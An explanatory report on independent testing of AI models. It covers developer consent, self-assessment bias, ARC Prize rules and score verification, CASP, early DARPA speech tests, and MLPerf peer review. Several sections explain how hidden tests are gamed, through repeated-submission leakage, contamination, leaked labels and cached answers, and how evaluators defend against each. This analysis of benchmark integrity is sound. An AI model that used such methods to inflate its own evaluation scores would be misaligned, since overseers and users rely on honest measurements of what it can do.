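# Independent Evaluation of AI Models: Verification, Developer Consent and the Effects of Public Rankings

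## Who tests AI models, and how a test becomes a public result

An independent evaluation of an AI model is a test run by an organisation that neither built the model nor sells it. The evaluator gives the model a series of tasks, scores the output and usually publishes the result. Developers, the companies or teams that build the models, also run their own tests, usually at greater length than any outsider, and publish the scores in their launch announcements. Independent results are useful to people with reason to doubt those announcements, such as a customer choosing between two products or an official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network.

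Most published results concern capability, meaning the share of a set of tasks that a model gets right. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, which a short program can mark, or open-ended problems, which a second language model often marks against a written rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the AI institutes and agencies of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside testers in July 2026. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguishes capability tests from evaluations that attack a model's safeguards, examine how it tends to behave, or measure how much it helps a person compared with an internet search.

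### The evaluators and what they need

A challenge is a contest in which the organisers publish a problem, rules and a deadline, and score every entry on the same tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, an American nonprofit, runs challenges built on abstract puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. Entry is voluntary, and entrants must give the organiser either the model itself or its answers to score.

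A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on many commercial models, publishes a widely read one. It can run most of the tests through the paid interface that any customer can use, so it needs little from a developer beyond an account, unless it wants a score ready on launch day.

Nonprofit evaluators more often want access or information that customers do not get. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can finish unaided, may need a model before its release, the full text of its intermediate reasoning, or answers from the developer's staff about how training went. Government institutes ask for much the same. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models before release by agreement with their developers. An institute studying cyberattacks may also want a version with the safeguards off, since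 a model can refuse a task that it is able to do. These categories overlap, as the ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs contests and also keeps a leaderboard of commercial models.

### One model, from access to consequences

Suppose a company called Alder has finished a language model called Heron, and an evaluator wants to test it. The evaluation will have six steps: access, testing, verification, developer review, publication and consequences.

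Alder gives the evaluator a login two weeks before launch. In doing so it gives consent to test, which is permission to run the evaluation. Consent to publish is permission to release the result, and Alder can grant the first while withholding the second. (Had Alder put Heron's weights on the internet, that is, the numbers that make up the trained model, the evaluator could have downloaded them and done without the login.)

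The evaluator then fixes its protocol: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. The scoring has to be the same for every model. Choosing prompts is harder, because wording that suits a rival may suit Heron badly, and readers would then learn little from Heron's low score about what it can do. An evaluator who wants to measure Heron's best performance will spend time on elicitation, adjusting prompts and settings to improve its results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who do this to record each change and its effect on the score.

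The tasks come from a hidden test set, which the evaluator keeps from developers to prevent contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. Suppose Alder has announced that Heron scored 68 per cent on a public test of 500 questions, but 100 of those questions were in Heron's training data without Alder's knowledge. If Heron gets all 100 right and can solve 60 per cent of unseen questions of this kind, it answers 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340 correctly, which is 68 per cent. On 500 equally hard hidden questions, it would score about 60 per cent. Chance differences in which questions are chosen move a score on a test of that size by roughly four points either way, so a drop of eight points is more than chance would normally produce.

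Before telling anyone, the evaluator checks Heron's score of 60. This pre-publication verification can involve rerunning the test, reading a sample of Heron's answers, or comparing the automatic marks on that sample with marks given by people.

Alder then sees a draft. Its engineers may find a real mistake, such as a setting that cut Heron's answers short, or they may simply dislike the score. The contract determines what they can do, from sending comments to stopping the release. If Alder agreed to the test but not to publication, the score of 60 can remain unpublished, and outsiders can't tell Heron from an untested model.

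If the result is published, it appears as a row on a leaderboard or in a report with Heron's name on it, sometimes held back until an agreed time. Customers, investors, officials and the people at Alder who built the model read it alongside the 68.

### The self-assessment trap

Nobody at Alder lied about the 68. Honest researchers often produce flattering figures for their own work, and *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) named the problem. In computational biology, the paper's field, referees and journals commonly require anyone publishing a new method of analysis to compare it with existing ones, so the inventor has to act as "judge, jury and executioner".

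Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and sorted them by the number of performance measures used and how well the method did. None of the 57 presented a method that was good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported their method as the best used only one or two measures. When a paper used more than two, most methods were not the best on all of them. Norel and colleagues attribute much of this to selective reporting, often inadvertent, in which researchers test a method only in the niche where it does well.

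Some wins are expected, since researchers publish methods they think are improvements. But even if every new method had a 95 per cent chance of beating its rivals, the chance of 57 wins in a row would be 0.95 to the power 57, or about 5 per cent, and it is hard to believe that any field has a 95 per cent success rate. Researchers may drop their losing methods before writing anything up, which would also produce a record with no losses, but the journal's readers would be no better off.

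A second survey, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, found the same pattern in research on programs that learn to sort items into known categories. None of the papers that introduced a method presented it negatively. The journals published far fewer papers that only compared existing methods, and these did not always identify a best method. The survey covered a single topic in seven hand-picked journals, so it adds little beyond evidence from a second field.

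Readers can sometimes learn from biased tables. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a statistician's post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics meeting where one speaker after another presented software for matching short stretches of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The statistician concluded that Bowtie was the best, which seems right because none of the speakers had a reason to favor it.

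All of this evidence comes from biology and statistics. AI developers have the same freedom to choose the benchmark, the prompt, the number of attempts and which competing models to report, and they have far more money at stake than a bioinformatician trying to publish a paper. If a developer compares its model with an equally good competitor on twenty benchmarks, its model will win on about ten by chance, and the developer can publish only those ten.

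After a public consultation, the US telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, published *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It calls AI developers' self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient" and cites a comment from the engineering association IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is a plain conflict of interest. The agency did not dismiss internal testing, since developers have better access to the relevant material and, in 2024, had more mature methods than outsiders. BSA, a software trade group, warned the agency that firms would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. This argument is self-interested but may well be true, which would be a reason for someone else to produce the public figures.

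One way to keep developers from choosing the tests for their own models is a challenge, in which an organiser fixes the tasks and the scoring and developers submit entries. DREAM Challenges, a contest organisation for biomedical algorithms that Stolovitzky helped to create, calls such contests "a successful resolution" of the problem, though it is judging its own work. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, are more cautious, saying that a result holds only for the data, the question and the scoring measure that the organisers chose. A large number of entrants also makes the winning score less reliable, because some entrants will score above their true ability by chance. If 200 equally good models that each solve 60 per cent of tasks took a 500-question test, and their errors were independent, the top score would be around 66 per cent.

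### Protein shapes and test sentences

The best-known example of this kind of testing is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and entrants try to predict the shape from the chain. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, or have just determined and not yet released. Entrants submit their predictions before the structures are released, and assessors then compare the predictions with the real shapes. *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods* describes CASP as the first challenge of this kind in the biosciences. Its most famous result came in 2020, when AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, scored around 90 out of 100 on moderately difficult proteins. Because DeepMind could not have seen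 the answers, biologists had good grounds to believe the score. The Canadian nonprofit Conscience, which argues for more such contests in *BEACON*, puts CASP in its 17th round and counts more than 100 challenges in later series such as DREAM.

Speech recognition had shared tests some years earlier. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA adopted what Stolovitzky and colleagues call the common task framework, with a stated problem, public training data and scoring on a hidden test set. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, chose the test material for DARPA's speech projects. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) gives the rules for an early round, in which Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN ran their systems on sets of 100 recorded sentences. Under these rules,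 HONG-KONG counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two. Participants could not use the test sentences to tune a system, except to try out different grammars, algorithms and designs. Pallett conceded that these exceptions limited later use of the sentences, since trying out many variations on them amounts to training on the test. After the February 1991 round, Pallett's *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* listed designing and coordinating the tests and analysing the results among NIST's duties.

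### Cooperation and independence

Carnegie Mellon and BBN, the two developers tested in 1987, helped design the test. The Bureau had planned 1,200 sentences for each type of system but cut the number to 100 after talks with DARPA, Carnegie Mellon, BBN and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because of processing times. BBN wanted speakers whose training recordings were complete, which largely determined the speakers the Bureau could use for systems trained on a single voice. Carnegie Mellon preferred sentences that took less than six seconds to read, so the Bureau left longer ones out of the live sessions. Each group could score its own output with its own software. Some of the grammars in use already fitted the full list of 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau had drawn the test.

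Pallett reported all this openly, and most of the requests were reasonable. The Bureau could hardly have run the tests without the two groups. But the builders of the 1987 machines had helped shape the published account of how well those machines understood speech.

Evaluators of commercial AI models need developers' cooperation to test unreleased systems, to see more than a customer sees, and to find out when a bad score is the fault of the test. But the public needs results that developers cannot shape. Evaluators who refuse all conditions may be able to test only released models, with the same access as a customer. Accepting conditions gives them more access, but readers then have to ask what those conditions excluded.

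The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off, told NTIA that internal testing is necessary where a developer cannot easily or securely give outsiders access. It wanted such developers to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one. This would be much better than no disclosure, but the public would still have to trust the developer's account of the results.

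## Entry rules, hidden questions and scoring in public challenges

The ARC Prize contest is a useful example because its organisers publish most of the rules and have tightened several to stop entrants from learning too much about the hidden questions. It runs on Kaggle, a contest platform that Google owns. Its puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen.

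### The ARC Prize contest

A task in ARC-AGI-2, the version in use since 2025, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every task the organisers kept was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

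The public tasks are for practice. Chollet and colleagues count 400 training tasks, while *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a personal guide, lists about 1,000, plus another 120 for a final local check. A set of 120 semi-private tasks produces the scores on the public standings while the contest is open. ARC Prize also uses these tasks to test commercial models over the internet, so the tasks have passed through other companies' servers, and Chollet and colleagues concede some risk of leakage. A separate set of 120 private tasks decides the winners. ARC Prize reported the 2025 private scores only once, after entries had closed.

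Entrants give Kaggle a program to run. In the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version made of small games with no stated rules or goal, Kaggle runs each program twice, according to ARC Prize's starter guide. The first run checks that the code works. The second starts when the entrant clicks to submit, and scores the program on the hidden games. The machines have no internet connection, so a program cannot send the hidden games to the entrant. This also excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its developer's servers.

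Computing power is also limited. In 2025 each ARC-AGI-2 entry ran on a machine with four L4 graphics cards, and ARC Prize valued the computing time at about $50. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting a language model of 176 billion parameters onto such a machine for twelve hours. Frieder, a 2026 entrant, cut out parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. A contest score therefore measures what a team can do on cheap hardware, and it can fall well below the best score anyone has reached. In December 2025 the best contest entry stood at 24 per cent, for about $0.20 a task. A commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a task, and a system the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 per cent at about $30, according to ARC Prize (2025).

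To win money, teams must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Since 2025 they have had to do so before they learn their private score, so a team can't find out it has won and then decide its method is too valuable to share. In 2026 ARC Prize also paid milestone prizes to teams that published their code in June or September, early enough for others to build on it.

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 per cent on the private tasks, or about 29 of 120. The next two teams scored 16.53 and 12.64 per cent. Fourth and fifth place were 0.14 points apart, less than the value of one task. No team came near the 85 per cent needed to release the $700,000 grand prize.

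A year later four teams passed 85 per cent. ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026), lists 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two competitions. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent of the private tasks, a score that EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The team Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent. Since the ARC-AGI-2 entries still ran on four L4 cards, better methods and better open models must account for most of the rise.

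### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test

Every score gives the entrant some information about the hidden questions, even if nobody outside the organisation sees them. For example, a team could submit a program that attempts only the tasks with large grids, and the score would show how many of those the program can solve. By repeating this with other features, the team could build up a rough description of the hidden test.

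In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can beat chance on a hidden test by using the scores from repeated submissions. On a test of n yes-or-no questions, the entrant submits k answer sheets filled in at random, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. The resulting sheet beats chance on that test by an amount of order √(k/n).

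The square root comes from combining many small chance advantages. A random sheet typically scores above or below half by an amount of order 1/√n, so each sheet the entrant keeps beats chance by about that much. In a vote of about k sheets, this advantage grows in proportion to k, while the random disagreements between sheets grow only as √k. Dividing the first by the second gives √k times 1/√n, or √(k/n).

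Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the entrant submits 400 random answer sheets. About 200 of them score 50 per cent or more, with an average of 51.3 per cent. If the entrant then submits the most common answer to each question among those 200 sheets, the combined sheet gets about 64 per cent of the hidden answers right. Resubmitting the highest-scoring single sheet would get only about 55 per cent. On 1,000 new questions, the combined sheet would score about 50 per cent, because the entrant has learned only an imperfect set of answers to the first test.

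Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what entrants learn about their scores. It compares each new submission's score with the team's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the old score stays up, and the entrant learns only that any improvement was too small.

With a step of five points in the same example, the first random sheet would almost always appear as 50. A later one would have to score above 55 to change that, which a random sheet does about once in 1,400 tries. There is roughly a three-in-four chance that the leaderboard would still show 50 after all 400 submissions. In that case, the vote would be worthless because the entrant could not tell the lucky sheets from the unlucky ones.

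An honest entrant's real improvement of four points would not show up either. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a well-chosen step, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples, however the entrant chooses each submission. Because the bound depends on k only through its logarithm, thousands of extra submissions do little damage. But the guarantee is loose for small tests. With 1,000 examples, the cube root of 1/n alone is 0.1, or ten points. For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that replaces the fixed step with a requirement that the improvement be larger than chance would explain. On real entries from a Kaggle contest, this version produced a leaderboard close to the original.

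The voting trick does not carry over directly to ARC, because a random grid is almost never right. Ordinary entrants may also do much less harm than the theory allows. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) cite research that found public rankings in past Kaggle contests predicted the rankings on private data remarkably well, even with thousands of teams. They work or have worked for Kaggle, but they say the finding surprised them. The finding suggests that most people submit to improve their models and very few to extract the answers.

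One 2025 result points weakly in the same direction. ARC Prize gives the third-placed team, MindsAI, 15.42 per cent in one place and 12.64 per cent in its table of private scores. The higher score is probably from the semi-private tasks. If so, the team's score fell by less than three points, which could easily happen by chance on 120 tasks.

Entrants have also found answers that the organisers left accessible. In a Kaggle contest on detecting radio signals from other civilisations, the files had been processed in order of their correct label and still carried their original timestamps, so a program could tell the classes apart without analysing the signal. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams discovered that a published research paper described the test data and included a graph of it. Limiting the scores shown to entrants would not have prevented either problem.

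### Caps, silent rounds and late questions

The simplest defence is a cap on submissions. ARC entrants in 2025 could submit once a day, according to one team's project notes, *01 Business Understanding*. A contest on the platform Zindi allowed 40 submissions a day and 400 overall. The organisers of a 2026 contest on estimating the behaviour of small neural networks cut the daily limit from 50 to 10 for its second phase, according to AIcrowd's announcement, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

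Capping submissions reduces an entrant's advantage only slowly, because the advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions. In the example above, cutting the submissions from 400 to 100 lowers the ignorant entrant's score only from about 64 per cent to about 57. ARC Prize's cap of one submission a day allowed 223 submissions between 26 March and 3 November 2025, more than the number of semi-private tasks, although the average team made only about ten. ARC Prize does not rely on that cap alone, since it uses the private tasks to decide the prizes.

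Withholding scores in the final round prevents entrants from using them to learn about the hidden test. In a contest on predicting how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, apparently held in 2020, the organisers froze the leaderboard two weeks before the end and opened a separate queue for final entries. Roberts, one of the organisers, told entrants that they could submit one valid entry a day to this queue and would learn only whether it had run. Their last entry counted. ARC Prize's private set works similarly. Entrants can still overfit to the practice leaderboard, but this will hurt their final result. The drawback is that a team may not discover a damaging mistake until the contest is over.

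Organisers can also wait to create the questions until the entries are in. CASP did this with protein shapes, and Sculley and colleagues describe newer examples. In CAFA 5, a contest on protein function, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software faults that people had reported in the meantime. Repeated submissions and contaminated training data cannot reveal answers that do not exist yet. But this defence only works in fields that keep producing new answers, and entrants must be willing to wait for them.

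### A sealed exam for language models

Public tasks can reveal what kind of questions a hidden test contains. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model referred to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The organisers concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, and that a model can overfit to a hidden test if the public tasks are similar enough to the hidden ones. They could not tell whether this was deliberate.

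Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose to hide the types of task as well. They base their proposal on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules and the general syllabus but see the problems only on the day. The organisers would invite outsiders to propose difficult tasks, choose among them, and lock the chosen set in a file. They would publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Developers would then submit their models and could not change them afterwards. The organisers would run every model with the same software and settings, publish the scores, and then release the questions and the scoring code so that others could check the work.

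A developer would get one attempt, so it could not use repeated scores to learn about the hidden questions. The protection is weaker if a company will not hand over its model, because the organisers would have to send the questions to the company's servers and could not tell if the company passed them to a different system. Cruz and Aji would therefore list such results separately.

Running every model with the same software can be unfair, because the same conditions suit some models much better than others. On ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 100 per cent with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the scores were 49.8 and 97.5 per cent.

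Secrecy also hides mistakes. Cruz and Aji cite a study of a popular set of school mathematics problems on which two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, made the same number of errors. After researchers removed the faulty questions, Llama had eight times as many errors as Claude. Outsiders could find such faults in an Olympiad only after the results were published. The organisers would have to look for them beforehand, and rerun every model if they found a fault in the scoring during the event.

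*LLM Olympiad* gives no budget, but its plan for a first trial allows a rough estimate:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Call for tasks | 4–6 weeks |
| Choosing and sealing tasks | 4 weeks |
| Call for models | 4–6 weeks |
| Running the models | 1–2 weeks |
| Releasing questions and code | 2–4 weeks |

The plan would take 15 to 22 weeks for 5 to 10 tasks, with between 1,000 and 5,000 questions in all. At the suggested limit of 30 seconds a question, 5,000 questions would take one model at most 42 hours. ARC Prize's $50 for a run, which took twelve hours in Frieder's case, works out at about $4 an hour, so a model small enough for that machine would cost about $175 to test. Larger models would cost more, but computing would probably still be a small part of the total cost. Separate groups would set the rules, guard the tasks, run the models and write the report, and people who write tasks would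 preferably be barred from entering a model in the same round. The organisers would publish the questions afterwards, so they would need a new set every time. Nobody has yet run such an event, so it is not clear that enough good question-writers would volunteer.

### NIST's continuous test

NIST, the US standards agency that ran the speech tests of the 1980s, now offers a hidden test with no closing date, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Testing was due to start in summer 2026. Anyone who accepts the evaluation plan and a participation agreement may submit a model, provided it works with NIST's software. But in the first of four phases, NIST is taking only a very limited number of outside models while it works out its procedures.

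The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), genomic data and events in video. Organisations can also give NIST their own data so that it can test models on their problem. NIST keeps the test data away from developers and treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

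The results go on a public website. NIST warns that, with so few tasks, a good score does not mean a model will do well on other data, and it forbids entrants from presenting a result as a government endorsement. Because testing is continuous, information leaked through repeated scores could also build up for longer than in a contest that ends in November. A limit on resubmissions, or something like the Ladder, would therefore matter more here than on Kaggle.

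### Entry as consent

A developer who enters a challenge usually consents to testing and publication at the same time, before seeing a score. An ARC Prize entrant accepts Kaggle's rules, lets Kaggle run the program, and sees the result appear on the public standings. Anyone who wants a prize also agrees to publish the code and let ARC Prize's technical team review the entry. The organisers keep some discretion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered a $150,000 bonus to the first eligible solution to reach 85 per cent, but according to Faisal, the four teams that passed the mark shared it.

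A team can leave by keeping its code closed, but it then gets no official private score, and ARC Prize removes prize-eligible teams that refuse to publish. By then, the team's semi-private score has already been public. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest on predicting which questions an AI system will answer correctly, requires the top ten teams to publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so a team in third place could drop out of the ranking by keeping its code private. In its public description of AITE, NIST promises publication and does not offer disappointed entrants a private score.

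Entrants can more easily stay anonymous when they enter a challenge than when it ends. Kaggle entrants can compete under a team name, as Chen did, but the winners' names and code become public. Stanford AIMS asked for every member's name, affiliation and email address before it accepted a team. Cruz and Aji propose hiding entrants' identities from any human judges where possible, as a step towards double-blind testing, and revealing them with the results.

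To enter the ARC Prize contest, a company that sells access to a closed model would have to give the model to Kaggle. To win a prize, it would also have to make the model freely available. ARC Prize tests such models outside the contest, under separate rules for verifying scores.

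## Checking a score before it is announced

ARC Prize's staff run a system themselves before they put its score on their Verified Leaderboard. Organisations had been quoting ARC-AGI scores in product launches and to investors. ARC Prize set up the verification programme because outsiders used such different tasks and prompts that their scores could not be compared.

### From a claim to a verified score

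Under the testing policy in force in November 2026, ARC Prize tests commercial models from companies whose paid interfaces bring in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many customers needs a model that is good at more than ARC puzzles. Everyone else can post a result on a Community Leaderboard, which gets a light review. ARC Prize's board picks a few exceptional open-source entries on it to verify, and sometimes asks a panel of academics for a second opinion. The panel reviews the general method but does not check every result.

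The board is selective partly because each test exposes the hidden tasks, even though ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to keep the data. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that entrants in the first four contests received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

A selected entrant supplies a Kaggle notebook that runs from start to finish with one click, in under twelve hours. ARC Prize's staff read the code to check that it follows the rules, does not record sensitive data and does not contact unknown services. Unlike contest entries, these programs may use the internet, call commercial models and rent outside computers. ARC Prize opens its own accounts with those services, so it receives the same service as any other customer. The staff then replace the public tasks with the semi-private ones and run the notebook.

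The run may cost at most $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that cost $38.99 a task, or roughly $4,700 for all 120. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it reproduces. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 a task, or $20,000 for 100 tasks, and 88 per cent at $20,000 a task, or $2 million. These were the first scores to beat ARC Prize's nominal human baseline, and it could not have verified either under today's cap.

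ARC Prize runs each system only once. A language model's output is partly random, so a second run would usually give a different score. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task in one half of the 120 tasks and a 10 per cent chance of solving each task in the other half. Its average score would be 50 per cent, but a single run would typically be off by nearly three percentage points. Averaging four runs would halve that error, at a cost of about $19,000 for a system like Land's.

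### The agreement test

ARC Prize then compares the entrant's semi-private score with its score on the public tasks. A system fitted to the public tasks should do worse on tasks that neither it nor its builders have seen. ARC Prize accepts the semi-private score if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The comparison dates from 2024, when ARC Prize added the semi-private set to ARC-AGI-1 and tried it out on several systems. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the scores:

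| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many small programs for each puzzle. The system icecuber won the 2020 contest by searching through possible programs. Its 17 per cent is close to the 20 per cent it scored on the private tasks that year, so its public score of 39 per cent is the unusual one. ARC Prize could not say why public scores were mostly higher, but suggested small samples, contamination, overfitting and easier public tasks as possible reasons. For icecuber, the 22-point gap is too big to be chance, and contamination is unlikely because icecuber was not a language model.

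The ten-point limit would reject icecuber and accept the other four. It would also accept any system that scored below 10 per cent on the public tasks, even if it solved none of the hidden ones. GPT-4o lost almost half its score but would still pass easily.

To see how often an honest system would fail by bad luck, take one with a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, public or hidden. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 semi-private ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces, is

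√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 points. Chance produces a gap of more than ten points about 7 per cent of the time, so the rule rejects few honest systems. The public tasks in this version are easier, though. If that alone gave an honest system a lead of five points on them, about 19 per cent of such systems would fail.

The limit is much too tight for ARC-AGI-2. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error rises to 6.5 points while the permitted gap shrinks to 3, so the rule would reject about 64 per cent of honest systems. Each set would need about 2,100 tasks to bring that down to 5 per cent. Partial credit helps slightly, because more than a third of the public tasks have two or three test grids. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that a solver with one of two grids right earns half credit for the task. Even if success on each grid were independent,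 the rule would still reject about 61 per cent of honest systems.

ARC Prize matched the sets by difficulty for people, but these figures are calculated as if it had drawn each set at random. Chollet and colleagues measured how often people solved each task and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. If the tasks people find hard are also hard for the system, this removes much of the luck in whether one set gets more easy tasks than the other. The remaining luck is in whether the system solves a given task on a particular attempt.

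For the system that solves half the tasks nine times in ten and the rest one time in ten, the quantity 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the formula becomes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, provided both sets contain the same mix. The standard error falls to 3.9 points, and the share of honest systems rejected falls to 44 per cent. That share would fall to 5 per cent only if the system solved half the tasks about 98.6 per cent of the time and the other half about 1.4 per cent. Human accuracy may also be a poor guide to which tasks are hard for a machine, since ARC Prize chooses tasks that people can do and machines can't. The rejection rate for a system scoring around 50 per cent is therefore probably near half.

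Land's solver scored 72.9 per cent on the semi-private tasks and, in Land's own run, 76.11 per cent on the public ones. The 3.2-point gap is just outside the limit, but ARC Prize listed the score as verified in February 2026. ARC Prize may not have had the limit then, or it may have compared different runs, since Land's public run cost only about half as much per task. The gap is no reason for suspicion, because it is only about half a standard error.

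A tight limit catches more overfitted systems. Suppose overfitting raises a system's public score to 60 per cent when it can solve only 50 per cent of new tasks. It would pass about 12 per cent of the time on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 36 per cent for a system that had not overfitted. On ARC-AGI-1, it would pass half the time. A pass on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore some evidence that a system has not overfitted, but a failure is only weak evidence that it has.

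Neither limit would catch a system trained on both sets, because its two scores would agree. ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over the years and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of leakage. For a single entrant, it treats a narrow gap as reassuring. Both readings are sensible, but because a narrow gap can support either one, it establishes little on its own.

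It is unclear whether a model should score higher on ARC-AGI-3's public games or its private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, describes the private games as significantly harder, but by November ARC Prize's policy described the public games as harder. A ten-point drop on the private games is ordinary if the paper is right, but suspicious if the policy is, even though the rule would allow it.

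### Competitors as reviewers

Competitors check each other's results in MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, had more than 125 member organisations in March 2026 (MLCommons, 2026). Competitors run the tests on their own machines, so the main risk is that one has broken a rule to look faster.

A May 2024 version of MLPerf's review rules allows about four weeks from submission to publication. Companies submit their code, logs and results on a Friday and spend the next week looking for faults in each other's work. Each must review at least one other company's submission, and any objection must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. In the second week, companies respond to objections and a committee decides on them. The third week is for fixes and final scores, and MLCommons publishes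 everything at once in the fourth.

The committee includes a representative of every company that submitted. It tries to reach "grudging consensus" and, if that fails, holds a vote. Each company has one vote, even when its own results are in question. MLPerf defends this as a balance of interests, since competitors sit on the committee too. The arrangement seems reasonable, because a rival chipmaker has both the knowledge and the incentive to find a trick, and most neutral auditors don't have both. It would work less well if all the large companies benefited from the same loose rule.

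Software does some of the checking. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a program that sends queries to the machine and times the responses. A company could cheat by storing answers and reusing them when a query repeats. Reviewers therefore run the test once with no repeated queries and once with many, and a machine that is much faster the second time is probably reusing answers. They also change the random seed, the number that fixes which queries the program sends, to catch machines tuned to one sequence.

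In the first round, in October 2019, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the division that required equivalent models. MLPerf released 166 of the results. Some results had missed the required accuracy or response time, even though the companies submitting them knew that rivals would read their code. Developers who publish scores without review presumably make at least as many mistakes.

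For phones, *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes a stricter check. Auditors reset the phone to its factory state, build the company's app from its source code and repeat the test. They accept the result if their figures are within 5 per cent of the submitted ones. A limit like this is easier to justify for speed than for puzzle scores, because the auditors are repeating the same measurement on the same device.

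Companies can withdraw some or all of their results until the Wednesday of the third week. The public cannot see anything before publication, and the committee's discussions are confidential, so a company whose result failed review can withdraw without outsiders finding out. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means the published table leaves out some failures.

In 2026 MLCommons started MLPerf Endpoints, a series in which companies can submit results at any time instead of waiting for a round. It has promised to keep the peer review and audits. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Nvidia announced its first results in the series on 16 November. Rolling submissions may make peer review harder to sustain, because a company with nothing of its own under review has less reason to spend a week reviewing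 a competitor's code.

Companies may also use the tests without submitting their results for review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that the results are unverified. ARC Prize asks the same of people who publish their own scores.

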